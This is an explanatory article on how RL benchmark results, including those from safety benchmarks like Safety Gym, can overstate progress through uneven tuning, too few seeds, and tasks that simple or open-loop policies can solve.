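# Simple Baselines and Inflated Claims of Progress in Safety-Oriented Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks

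## What a safety benchmark measures and how a claim of progress can mislead

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Researchers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. They compare methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, and usually support a new method by showing that it scores higher than older ones. Safety benchmarks also count the unsafe events that occur during the tasks.

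Other researchers have several times rechecked such a result, giving an older, simpler method the same care as the new one, and found that the simple method did as well or better. Some of those results came from safety benchmarks.

### A robot, a goal and some hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) describes Safety Gym, OpenAI's suite of simulated safety tasks. In one task, a small robot on a flat floor should reach a circle while keeping out of other circles, the hazards, scattered around the floor. The robot can turn and drive forwards or backwards.

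The agent is the program that controls the robot. At each time step it receives sensor readings, picks an action and gets a reward. It gets a little reward for moving towards the goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. After 1,000 steps the episode ends and the simulator shuffles the layout. The return is the total reward in an episode, and the policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks actions based on sensor readings.

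Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the return papers report is not quite what most algorithms maximise. Most algorithms maximise a discounted sum, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, while papers report the undiscounted total. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of its value in the discounted sum.

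A training run starts from a network with random weights and, for Safety Gym's simpler robots, lasts ten million steps, or ten thousand episodes. Chance affects both the initial weights and the experience that follows. Because that experience depends on what the agent has already learned, early luck can compound. A number called the seed fixes this randomness, and two runs that differ only in seed can end with very different policies. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to a single lab rat and the algorithm to its subspecies. By this analogy, judging an algorithm from one run is like describing a subspecies after watching one rat run one maze.

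Researchers also pick settings called hyperparameters before training, such as how large a step to take at each update, how big the network is, and how much experience to collect between updates. Recent algorithms have dozens. Castro says that an algorithm's performance often depends more on these settings than on its mathematical properties. If that is right, a comparison between two algorithms can easily end up measuring the difference in their settings.

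### Return, cost and the limit

The hazards bring in a second number. Safety Gym adds a cost of 1 for every step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as standing in a hazard, and keeps that count apart from the reward. The designer sets a limit, d, on the average cost per episode. Ray and colleagues used 25, so on average the robot may spend 25 of its 1,000 steps in trouble. Constrained RL is the problem of finding the policy π that solves

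> maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, the sums run over one episode, and E is the average over the episodes that π produces.

A policy can meet the limit on that average and still be very unsafe in some episodes. Nine episodes with no unsafe steps and one with 250 give an average of exactly 25 per episode, which satisfies the constraint. Results tables then average over seeds as well. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained with ten seeds per setting and still saw so much variation that a method with a good average could produce individual runs that broke the limit.

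Ordinary RL algorithms maximise one number and have no place for a constraint. The usual way round this is to put a price on cost. Choose a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, and

> maximise E[Σ rₜ] − λ(E[Σ cₜ] − d)

If λ stays fixed, λd is the same for every policy, so the problem becomes ordinary RL with a reward of rₜ − λcₜ at each step. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard earns 2 extra points of reward but takes 10 unsafe steps. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for those steps is 1 point and the better policy takes the shortcut, but at λ = 0.3 the penalty is 3 points and the better policy goes around the hazard.

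Nobody can tell beforehand which λ corresponds to a limit of 25. This is Ray and colleagues' main objection to fixed penalties. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful, since a robot that stays put in a safe spot avoids every penalty. The common remedy is to adjust λ during training. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the average cost C and replaces λ with λ + η(C − d), or with zero if that is negative, where η is a small step size. The penalty therefore rises while the robot is over the limit and falls while it is under.

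Ray and colleagues proposed scoring methods on average return, average cost per episode, and cost rate, which is the total cost over the training run divided by the number of steps. They included the cost rate because a robot that learns in the real world does its damage while learning. Under their rules, a policy that exceeds the cost limit ranks below every policy that stays within it, whatever its return. Among policies that stay within the limit, one beats another only if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. Many pairs of methods therefore have no winner, which is easy to miss when a paper's abstract reports a single headline number.

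### PPO, TRPO and simple baselines

Many of the safety methods build on two general-purpose algorithms, TRPO and PPO. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which at each update raises the estimated return as far as it can within a fixed bound on how much the policy may change. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO as a simpler substitute. PPO replaces the bound with a clipped objective that removes any gain from making an action much more or less likely than it was before the update.

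A baseline is a method that researchers run alongside a new one for comparison. A simple baseline has few components, adds few hyperparameters and is older than the method under test. PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with an adjustable penalty on safety cost, fits this description because it adds only a penalty weight that changes during training, and that weight's step size, to an algorithm from 2017. Simplicity is relative, since PPO was the new method in 2017 and appealed to researchers partly because it did not need some of TRPO's machinery.

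Some baselines are even simpler, such as random play. Patterson and colleagues recall that one of them once submitted a paper on learning to play the card game hearts, and a reviewer complained that he could not interpret the scores without results against a random player. They say the reviewer was right and the added comparison made the paper stronger. They also argue that simple methods matter because if a complicated method only ties with a simple one, some of its parts contribute nothing. This conclusion applies only to the benchmark tested, since parts that don't help on an easy task may help on a harder one.

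Even with good baselines, a ranking can depend on how the results are summarized. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games. By average reward over all of training, PPO won 30 games and ACER won 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19. They reported both counts, so readers can see that PPO learned faster and ACER more often finished higher. If they had reported only one, readers could have concluded that one algorithm was simply better.

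### Four ways a gain can be unreal

A higher score for a new method may fail to show progress for any of these reasons:

1. The researchers tuned the baseline less than their own method, so part of the gap reflects the tuning.
2. They ran too few seeds, and the gap is luck.
3. A policy can score well on the task without the ability that the paper claims to have shown.
4. The score does not measure safety, so a better score can leave the danger where it was.

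Uneven tuning can occur without bad faith. Patterson and colleagues describe a "designer's curse", in which researchers who have spent months with their own algorithm know how to get the best out of it but have given the baselines far less attention. Trying more settings also inflates the best result by chance. If 100 settings are equally good and each is measured with normally distributed noise, the best measured result will be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. With 10 settings, it will be about 1.5 standard errors above. A team that tries 100 settings for its own method and 10 for the baseline therefore gets a lead of roughly one standard error from the extra search alone.

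At a minimum, researchers should try the same number of hyperparameter settings for each method and then rerun each method's best setting on new seeds. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) warns against comparing a new method's score on its tuning seeds with the baseline's score on new seeds.

Patterson and colleagues reran a well-known comparison from the 2018 paper that introduced Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). That paper had compared SAC with an older algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, using five seeds. When Patterson and colleagues followed the paper's procedure with 30 seeds, SAC's average score was lower than the published figure and its scores varied more. They matched the published average after adding 10,000 random actions at the start of training, a step that was in some of the code but not in the paper. They roughly reproduced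 the narrow spread only by keeping the best 5 of their 30 seeds, which they did purely as a test and describe as bad practice.

Then they ran DDPG with tuned settings. Without the random start, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better, and the random start helped both algorithms. This does not prove that the original team selected seeds, and one of the improvements to DDPG became public only in the same year as the SAC paper. The comparison also covers only one task. Still, the original gap on Half-Cheetah looks like weak evidence for SAC's design.

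Experiments commonly use five random seeds, which is often too few. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes how Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and got average learning curves that looked as if they came from two different algorithms.

Running more seeds does not help if an agent can score well without the skill the task is meant to test. The original Atari console is deterministic, so an agent can in principle do well by replaying a fixed sequence of joystick moves without looking at the screen. Castro describes the usual defence, which is to make the emulator repeat the previous action at random moments. In the robot task, an agent could learn a fixed layout and avoid the hazards by memorising a series of turns, without being able to detect them, so the layout is shuffled after every episode. Ray and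 colleagues also ran plain PPO and TRPO, with no information about cost, to check that an agent that ignores the hazards runs into them. Without this check, a task might be safe for any competent policy, and every safety method would appear to work. A do-nothing policy provides the opposite check. A robot that parks on a clear patch of floor has a cost of zero, so a low cost means little unless the return is reported with it.

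The last item on the list is the hardest to test for because it concerns the choice of what to count. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task, for example, there is a vase on the floor, but hitting it doesn't count against the robot's safety score. A robot could therefore break the vase and still score perfectly on safety. This omission was deliberate, to keep the level easy, but designers of real systems leave things out by accident, and the formula above can't reveal what is missing.

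For AI models more broadly, *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the safety benchmarks rise and fall with general capability. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. A higher score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a safety technique works, although the benchmark still has some value, since a robot that steers better probably does hit fewer hazards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and concluded that the field should borrow from established risk management, starting by mapping what it can and cannot measure.

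Tuning can make a safety score misleading even when the comparison is fair. A researcher who tries 50 settings in a simulator and reports only the cost rate of the best one omits the unsafe events in the other 49. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of simulators in RL research, objects to this practice when the simulator stands in for learning in the real world, because failed trials on a real robot cannot be undone. The objection is much weaker if the plan is to train in simulation and deploy the finished policy. But Safety Gym's rationale for measuring cost during training was that more learning would move into the real world.

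An inflated claim about safety can harm people outside the field, whereas one about a video game mostly wastes other researchers' time. Someone who believes that a method keeps cost under the limit may let a robot work closer to people, or remove a physical barrier that was actually preventing injuries. An injury may then be the first sign that the method doesn't work. Patterson and colleagues would rather give the baseline a small advantage than risk over-claiming. That seems the right way to err when the claim is about safety, although a baseline that looks better than it is can also hide a safety method that works.

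## Atari with 100,000 steps: gains that few seeds could not support

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR on simulated locomotion tasks. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) wrongly lists SAC and TD3 among the algorithms tested.) They ran TRPO ten times on Half-Cheetah and split the runs into two groups of five, whose average learning curves were far apart. A t-test over the whole of training gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence that the groups came from different algorithms.

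That p-value probably overstates the evidence, since neighbouring points on a learning curve come from the same runs and are not independent. There are also 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some of them will show a large gap. The experiment therefore shows that such a gap can happen, but not how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* estimates the frequency by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of DDPG on Half-Cheetah and testing whether they differ. Because all the runs used the same algorithm, any significant difference was a false positive. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gave them slightly more than 5% of the time. In another of the paper's examples, two sets of five runs of the same DDPG code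 differed significantly under both tests, with p = 0.031.

Implementations, as well as seeds, were a hidden source of variation. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same network and settings on Half-Cheetah, and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher can therefore get a weak TRPO baseline just by choosing one implementation over another, and may well do so by accident.

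### How many seeds a difference needs

Suppose two methods have n runs each, and each method's scores vary around its true average with standard deviation σ. The gap between the measured averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the gap is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

Now let the true difference be Δ. The measured gap varies around Δ, and a researcher who wants to detect the difference 80% of the time (a power of 80%) needs Δ to sit 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Hence

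> Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

and, squaring both sides and solving for n,

> n = 2(z for significance + z for power)² σ²/Δ²

If the true difference is half a standard deviation, σ²/Δ² is 4 and n = 2 × 2.8² × 4 ≈ 62.7, so each method needs 63 seeds. Halving the difference would quadruple that number.

By the same formula, a comparison with the usual five seeds can reliably detect only differences of about 1.8 standard deviations. With ten seeds, the number Spoor and colleagues used in safe RL, this falls to about 1.25. For language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that confirming a two-point gain takes about 99 seeds.

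With five seeds, the test will still detect a true difference of half a standard deviation roughly 12% of the time. But to pass the test, the measured gap has to exceed 1.24 standard deviations, two and a half times the true difference. So if researchers mostly publish the results that pass, even the real improvements in the literature will look much bigger than they are. A replication that only tests whether there is a difference would not reveal this exaggeration.

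The formula also needs σ, which nobody knows in advance. A pilot study of five runs tends to underestimate σ, and *How Many Random Seeds?* gives an example in which ordinary bad luck in the pilot leads a researcher to plan 7 seeds when the right number is 17. It recommends using at least 20 runs in the pilot and then more seeds than the formula prescribes.

Run scores also often don't follow a bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, and only about 32% of the resulting distributions showed no significant departure from normality. On a task where the agent should swing up a pendulum, about 30% of PPO runs failed, so the average score falls between those of the successful and failed runs and is typical of neither. Adding seeds shrinks the confidence interval around the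 average towards zero width, but it doesn't reduce the spread between runs, which matters most to someone who puts one trained policy into one robot.

### 18,200 training runs

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets agents play several dozen games written for the Atari 2600 console. In the standard test, an agent trains for 200 million screen frames per game. Atari 100k rewards fast learning by allowing only 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 of these games. Researchers rescale each game's scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. They then average the scores over runs and usually report the median across games.

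The paper that introduced the benchmark used a badly tuned baseline. As Castro recounts, it claimed that its new method, SimPLe, outperformed Rainbow. Rainbow is a 2018 algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN, the 2015 network that learned to play Atari games from the screen. Van Hasselt and colleagues then tuned Rainbow for short training, which made it much stronger. Their version, data-efficient Rainbow (DER), was the baseline that several later methods had to beat.

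Most papers on the benchmark had used three or five runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) used 100 for each method. They compared two retuned versions of Rainbow, DER and OTR, with three newer methods: DrQ, which trains on altered copies of the screen images, and CURL and SPR, which each add a learning task to help the network interpret the screen. Including a variant of DrQ and a second set of 100 runs per game for DER, they made 18,200 training runs, which took between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

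They then drew samples from each pool of 100 runs, each sample containing as many runs as the original paper had used, and computed the median score. Repeating this 100,000 times shows the range of medians that the original team could have published with different random seeds. The ranges were wide, and some of the published medians lay far above or below the centre of their range. DER probably beats OTR, although the published numbers ranked OTR higher.

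CURL is the more instructive case because it used 20 runs, more than any other paper in the comparison. It evaluated the agent ten times during training and reported the best result, whereas the usual practice is to report the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published result. DER was also better under the usual rule. More seeds would not have fixed the problem, because the maximum of several noisy evaluations is too high on average regardless of the number of runs.

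The results for the SUNRISE method used the best of eight hyperparameter settings for each game, with three runs per setting. To measure the effect of this selection, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a hyperparameter that did nothing, "tuned" it over eight values, and kept the best value for each game. On these real agents, uneven search alone inflated DER's scores enough to reproduce much of SUNRISE's advantage over DER.

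The median is also biased when there are few runs, because noise in the game averages changes which games land in the middle. For SPR, the expected median from 5 runs differs from the one from 100 runs by 0.03, while its improvement over the DrQ variant was about 0.08. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that medians on this benchmark need 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assume are plenty. When they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement.

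Publishing the seeds would not help much either. Agarwal and colleagues ran DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because GPU computations are slightly random. Besides, readers want to know how the algorithm performs on new seeds.

### Three ways to summarise the runs

Agarwal and colleagues recommend other summaries, which a small invented example can illustrate. Two methods, X and Y, play four games, with two runs per game:

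| Game | X, run 1 | X, run 2 | Y, run 1 | Y, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

X's eight scores average 1.0, which looks like human level, but more than half of the total comes from a single run of game D. The interquartile mean (IQM) excludes that run because it drops the lowest two and highest two of the eight scores and averages the rest, which gives (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4 = 0.45. For Y, the IQM is 0.30. The IQM uses half of all runs, whereas the median of the game averages depends on only the one or two games in the middle, and nearly half the games could drop to zero without changing it. On Atari 100k, the IQM also needs far fewer runs than the median to give a stable estimate.

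The IQM has a drawback for safety because it ignores the best and worst quarters of runs, and a dangerous policy would turn up in the worst quarter. If the scores were costs instead of returns, a method could send one training run in five far over the limit without affecting its IQM. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also reporting the mean of the bottom 25% of runs when the hardest cases matter. For costs, this would be the mean of the top 25%.

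The second tool is the stratified bootstrap confidence interval, which estimates how much the IQM might have differed with other runs. It resamples each game's runs with replacement, keeping the original number of runs per game. For X, one draw might give 0.1 and 0.1 in game A, 0.2 and 0.4 in B, 1.1 and 1.1 in C, and 0.6 and 4.8 in D. The IQM of this new set is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.1)/4 = 0.575. The procedure is repeated tens of thousands of times, and the 95% interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results, here from 0.30 to about 0.78. "Stratified" means that runs never move between games, so every resampled set has the same mix of easy and hard games as the original.

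The interval in this example is too narrow, because two runs per game can't show the full range of a method's results. Even so, it includes Y's 0.30. When intervals overlap, the next step is to compute an interval for the difference between the methods, because two intervals can overlap even when the methods clearly differ.

The third tool, the probability of improvement, compares the methods more directly by estimating how likely a run of X is to beat a run of Y on a random game. Within each game, every run of X is compared with every run of Y, with a win counted as 1 and a tie as ½. In game A, X's 0.5 beats both of Y's runs and its 0.1 loses to both, so X scores 2 out of 4. It scores 3 out of 4 in games B and C and 2 out of 4 in D, for an average of 0.625. The measure doesn't reflect the size of the wins, so a method that is 1% better everywhere and a method that is twice as good everywhere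 can both score 1.

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published results on other benchmarks. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels, several claimed improvements were only 50–70% likely. The method UCB-DrAC had a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, the method it claimed to improve on. On the full ALE, researchers considered the algorithm C51 substantially better than DQN, but when DQN used Adam, a newer optimiser, the two methods' intervals overlapped heavily.

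Some of the gains were real. SPR beats DER on Atari 100k, but the difference is statistically significant only with more than 15 runs.

### The choice of games, and a baseline from 2016

All these intervals describe what would happen with new seeds on the same games. If the ranking depends on the games, more seeds will only make the estimates for those games more precise. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of the Atari games, using five seeds, the IQM and stratified bootstrap intervals, and found that which one ranks higher can depend on the subset. He recommends tuning on one set of games, comparing on another, and looking at results game by game instead of in aggregate.

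Rainbow's extra parts can improve performance. Tanaka and Mahmood ran both Rainbow and DQN 100 times, for 50 million steps, on five games that earlier work had selected to represent the whole suite. On a scale from 0 to 100, Rainbow's median run averaged about 57 across the games and DQN's about 23, and Rainbow's near-worst runs did better than DQN's near-best. The spread between runs was about the same for both, so the added complexity improved performance but not reliability, at least on those games and with that much training.

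With little training, the dueling network, a 2016 change to DQN, outperformed three later algorithms in Korkmaz (2026), *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*. A dueling network estimates separately how good the current situation is and how much better or worse each action would make it. Its median score on Atari 100k was 0.230. The medians for C51, QR-DQN and IQN, which learn the whole distribution of future rewards instead of just the average, were 0.094, 0.082 and 0.053.

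Papers on Atari 100k had compared their methods with descendants of Rainbow, which also learns a distribution, because Rainbow was among the best algorithms at 200 million frames. Korkmaz argues that there was no reason to expect this ranking to hold with far less data. A more flexible model needs more data before its flexibility helps, and she proves, for a simplified setting with linear models, that a smaller and less accurate model can do better than a larger one with few episodes and worse with many.

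This matters particularly for DrQ, which is a dueling network plus image augmentation. The DrQ paper reported an 82% gain over DER, but DrQ's published score is 11% higher than the plain dueling network's. The plain network scores 15% higher than DrQ did when Agarwal and colleagues re-ran it.

The broader claim needs caution, partly because it rests on the median, which Agarwal and colleagues found to be the least reliable summary on this benchmark. On the mean, the dueling network (0.292) trails C51 (0.311) and an older variant of DQN called Double-Q (0.317), although it leads again on the 20th percentile. Korkmaz also gave every baseline the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper. That is fair for comparing DrQ with the dueling network, but researchers had chosen those settings for a dueling network, and C51 or IQN might do better with settings chosen for them. The result against DrQ still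 looks solid enough to undermine the 82%, but the result against C51 and its relatives may partly be another case of uneven tuning.

Korkmaz also objects to the benchmark itself. The SimPLe paper chose the 26 games from those on which either SimPLe or Rainbow did well, so the test may have favoured certain kinds of algorithm from the start.

### When a hundred seeds cost too much

Few researchers have enough compute to run this many seeds. Five runs on the full set of Atari games take more than 1,000 GPU days, by an estimate that Agarwal and colleagues cite. At that rate, 63 runs would take about 35 GPU years per method. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, conclude that rigorous benchmarking will often require a prohibitive amount of compute, and that the field needs another kind of experiment alongside it. If only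 large companies could meet a strict rule on seeds, the rule would also exclude many of the people who might check those companies' claims.

To reduce the number of runs needed, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) propose in *AdaStop* to start with five per method, test for a difference, and add five more only if the evidence is still unclear, up to a fixed maximum. Repeated testing would normally raise the rate of false positives, but their test corrects for this. In their example, five runs each were enough to separate SAC from PPO on Half-Cheetah. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, ten runs separated SAC from DDPG and TRPO, but 30 were not enough to separate it from PPO. The method handles one task at a time, and Mathieu and colleagues regard the proper way to combine results across Atari games as an open problem.

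Researchers could probably also do more runs than they currently do. Mathieu and colleagues counted 18 papers at ICML 2022, a major conference, that used a popular set of simulated locomotion tasks. Eleven of them used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten, even though these tasks need much less compute than Atari.

Interval estimates still help researchers who can do only a handful of runs, because a stratified bootstrap pools the games. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, and Agarwal and colleagues found that 95% intervals for the overall IQM were about right with as few as ten runs per game but too narrow with three. An interval for a single game needs 20 to 30 runs or more, which agrees with the advice in *How Many Random Seeds?* not to bootstrap fewer than 20. Pooling helps much less on a safety benchmark with only a few tasks.

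A confidence interval shows the range of improvements consistent with the data, which often includes zero. This keeps readers from mistaking a lucky result for a real improvement, though it can't add information that the runs don't contain. Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to labeling results "significant" or "not significant", partly because readers tend to take "not significant" as proof that two methods are equal. For example, SPR and DER would have looked equal under such a test with 5 to 15 runs.

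The same caution applies to anyone who defends a simple baseline. "The simple method does just as well" is a claim that the difference is close to zero, and five seeds support it no better than they support a claim of progress. To show a tie, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then make enough runs for the whole confidence interval to fall within that margin.

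## Locomotion and StarCraft: tasks that simple or unseeing policies could solve

More seeds and fairer tuning would have settled most of the Atari disputes. Simple methods have also done well on simulated locomotion and StarCraft battles, but partly because some of those tasks need less skill than researchers had assumed, a problem that running more seeds can't reveal.

The locomotion tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each task, a policy controls a jointed body, such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah or a humanoid. At each step the policy receives joint angles and velocities and sets the torque of each motor. It earns reward mostly for moving forward. By 2017, researchers treated success on these tasks as a proof of concept for a new deep RL algorithm, and they generally assumed that running required a neural network with several layers.

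### Policies that consist of one matrix

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tried about the simplest policy that still uses the sensors:

> a = Ws + b

Here, s is the list of sensor readings, a is the list of torques, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. They trained this policy with the natural policy gradient, an older algorithm related to TRPO, and compared it with published TRPO scores for neural networks. The linear policy scored 3,651 against the network's 3,668 on Hopper, 6,440 against 6,482 on Humanoid, and 4,149 against 4,800 on Half-Cheetah. A slightly richer policy, which first passes the readings through fixed random sine functions, beat the network on five of the six tasks.

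That count uses scores with the exploration noise off. With the noise on, the richer policy wins only three. The learning curves also average only three seeds, so the results are too weak to rank the policies. But they are strong evidence against the assumption that these tasks need deep networks.

Rajeswaran and colleagues blamed the design of the tasks. Every episode starts the robot in nearly the same pose, and most tasks end the episode if it falls, so a policy only has to work close to one repeating cycle of movement. The trained walker fell over after a small push and could not get up, and the swimmer could not turn back after being rotated.

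### Augmented random search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, kept the linear policy and replaced the training algorithm with something much cruder. Augmented random search (ARS) starts with a weight matrix M full of zeros and repeats four steps:

1. Draw N random matrices δ of the same shape as M.
2. For each δ, run one episode with the weights M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number, and record the two returns, r⁺ and r⁻.
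3. Keep the b directions whose better side earned the most, and drop the others.
4. Move M towards the better side of each remaining direction, in proportion to the gap between its two returns.

The last step is

> M ← M + (α / bσ) Σ (r⁺ − r⁻) δ

where α is a step size and σ is the standard deviation of the 2b returns in the sum.

Suppose the policy has a single weight, 2, with ν = 0.1 and α = 0.02. The first direction is δ = 1, and the weights 2.1 and 1.9 give rewards of 130 and 110. The second is δ = −0.5, and the weights 1.95 and 2.05 give rewards of 115 and 125. The sum is 20 × 1 + (−10) × (−0.5) = 25. Both terms are positive because the larger weight gets the higher reward in each pair. Since σ is about 7.9, the weight rises by 0.02 × 25 / (2 × 7.9), or about 0.03.

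Dividing by σ matters because returns vary much more late in training, when a small change in the weights can make a robot that was running well fall. Without this division, Humanoid's updates after 300 rounds would be about a thousand times larger than at the start. ARS also rescales each sensor reading by its running mean and standard deviation, and it could not learn Humanoid without this step. The core of the method is at least 50 years old. It uses only the total return of each episode, without estimating how much each action contributed, and many researchers believed that such methods needed far more data than deep RL.

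The table compares ARS with the best deep RL score that Mania and colleagues list for the same amount of training.

| Task | Training steps | ARS | Best deep RL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | 120 (TRPO) |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | 2,300 (PPO) |
| Half-Cheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | 1,900 (PPO) |
| Walker | 1 million | 894 | 3,500 (PPO) |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 (SAC) |
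| Walker | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 (SAC) |
| Half-Cheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 (SAC) |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 (SAC) |

ARS leads in five of the eight rows, but the comparison favors it. Mania and colleagues chose its settings for each task on three seeds and reported its scores on the same three, while they read the deep RL scores off published graphs. They also trained ARS without the bonus that several of the tasks give for every step on which the robot has not fallen, because ARS learned to stand still when the bonus was included. They restored the bonus for scoring.

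On Humanoid the bonus is 5 points per step, so a robot that stands still for a full episode earns almost 5,000. If the robots in the 2017 comparison stayed upright throughout, less than a quarter of their 6,440 and 6,482 points came from moving forward. One ARS policy averaged 11,600 on Humanoid, which Mania and colleagues believed was the highest score in the literature, although it was the best from all the settings and seeds they tried.

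The savings in compute are harder to dispute. On one 48-CPU machine, ARS took a median of 21 minutes to reach 6,000 points on Humanoid. Evolution Strategies, a similar search method that trains neural networks, took 10 minutes on 1,440 CPUs. That is about 16 hours of CPU time for ARS and 240 for Evolution Strategies. TRPO took around a day.

ARS needed so little computation that Mania and colleagues could rerun it on 100 new seeds. It trained successful policies about 70% of the time on every task except Walker, where it succeeded only 20% of the time. ARS's lead over SAC on Walker is therefore unreliable, since it rests on three seeds. Some Humanoid runs produced robots that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

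Mania and colleagues acknowledged that tuning had helped their own method. Adding step 3 cut the episodes needed on Walker from 89,600 to 24,000, but neither number includes the episodes they spent on tuning. They asked whether a fair measure of data use should count those too. They also tested ARS on the linear quadratic regulator, a classic control theory problem for which the best possible controller is known. Another simple baseline, an older method that estimates how the system behaves and then calculates a controller, needed orders of magnitude less data than ARS.

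### Walking without looking

A linear policy still reads the sensors. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed them from the policy and moved each joint in a fixed rhythm:

> qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here qᵢ is the target angle of joint i, aᵢ sets the size of its swing, bᵢ its centre and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is not, roughly as a leg swings forward and then pushes against the ground. All joints share these two speeds. The policy is open-loop because every target can be computed before the episode starts. A general-purpose optimiser tunes the parameters using only the return of each episode.

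Each method trained for one million steps on ten seeds, with these average scores:

| Task | Oscillators | ARS | PPO | DDPG | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 1,241 | 796 | 265 | 4,514 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2,400 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 267 | 334 | 25 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 444 | 1,817 | 563 | 3,192 |

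The oscillators do about as well as PPO overall, with 800 times fewer parameters. (PPO has the same score and error on Hopper and Walker in the published results, so one of those entries is probably a copying mistake.) SAC is far ahead on every task except Swimmer, and tripling the oscillators' training budget does not close the gap. So a policy can walk on these tasks without sensors, but it can't run nearly as fast as the best deep RL policies.

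The setup gave the oscillators some help in two ways. First, each oscillator had a search range chosen for its task, while the deep RL methods mostly kept the settings from their original papers. Second, the oscillators output only target angles, and a separate motor controller turns these into torques by reading the actual joint angles and velocities. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually have one. That is reasonable, but the system as a whole still uses sensor feedback.

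They then added noise to one sensor, or made it fail by fixing its output at zero or at a large constant. SAC's performance collapsed quickly, while PPO and ARS got worse more gradually. The oscillators were necessarily unaffected, because they never receive that reading. They also trained a version of SAC with noise on the same sensor. It learned to ignore the sensor and still scored well, so the original SAC policy had come to depend on a reading it did not need. Under random pushes, the oscillators did worse than the other policies, because they cannot detect that they are off balance.

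SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, while the oscillators' speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. SAC had learned jerky, high-frequency commands that could damage the motors. The test shows that a ranking in simulation can reverse on hardware, which matters if the method was chosen for its benchmark score. It does not show that deep RL fails on real robots, because Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulator's physics during training.

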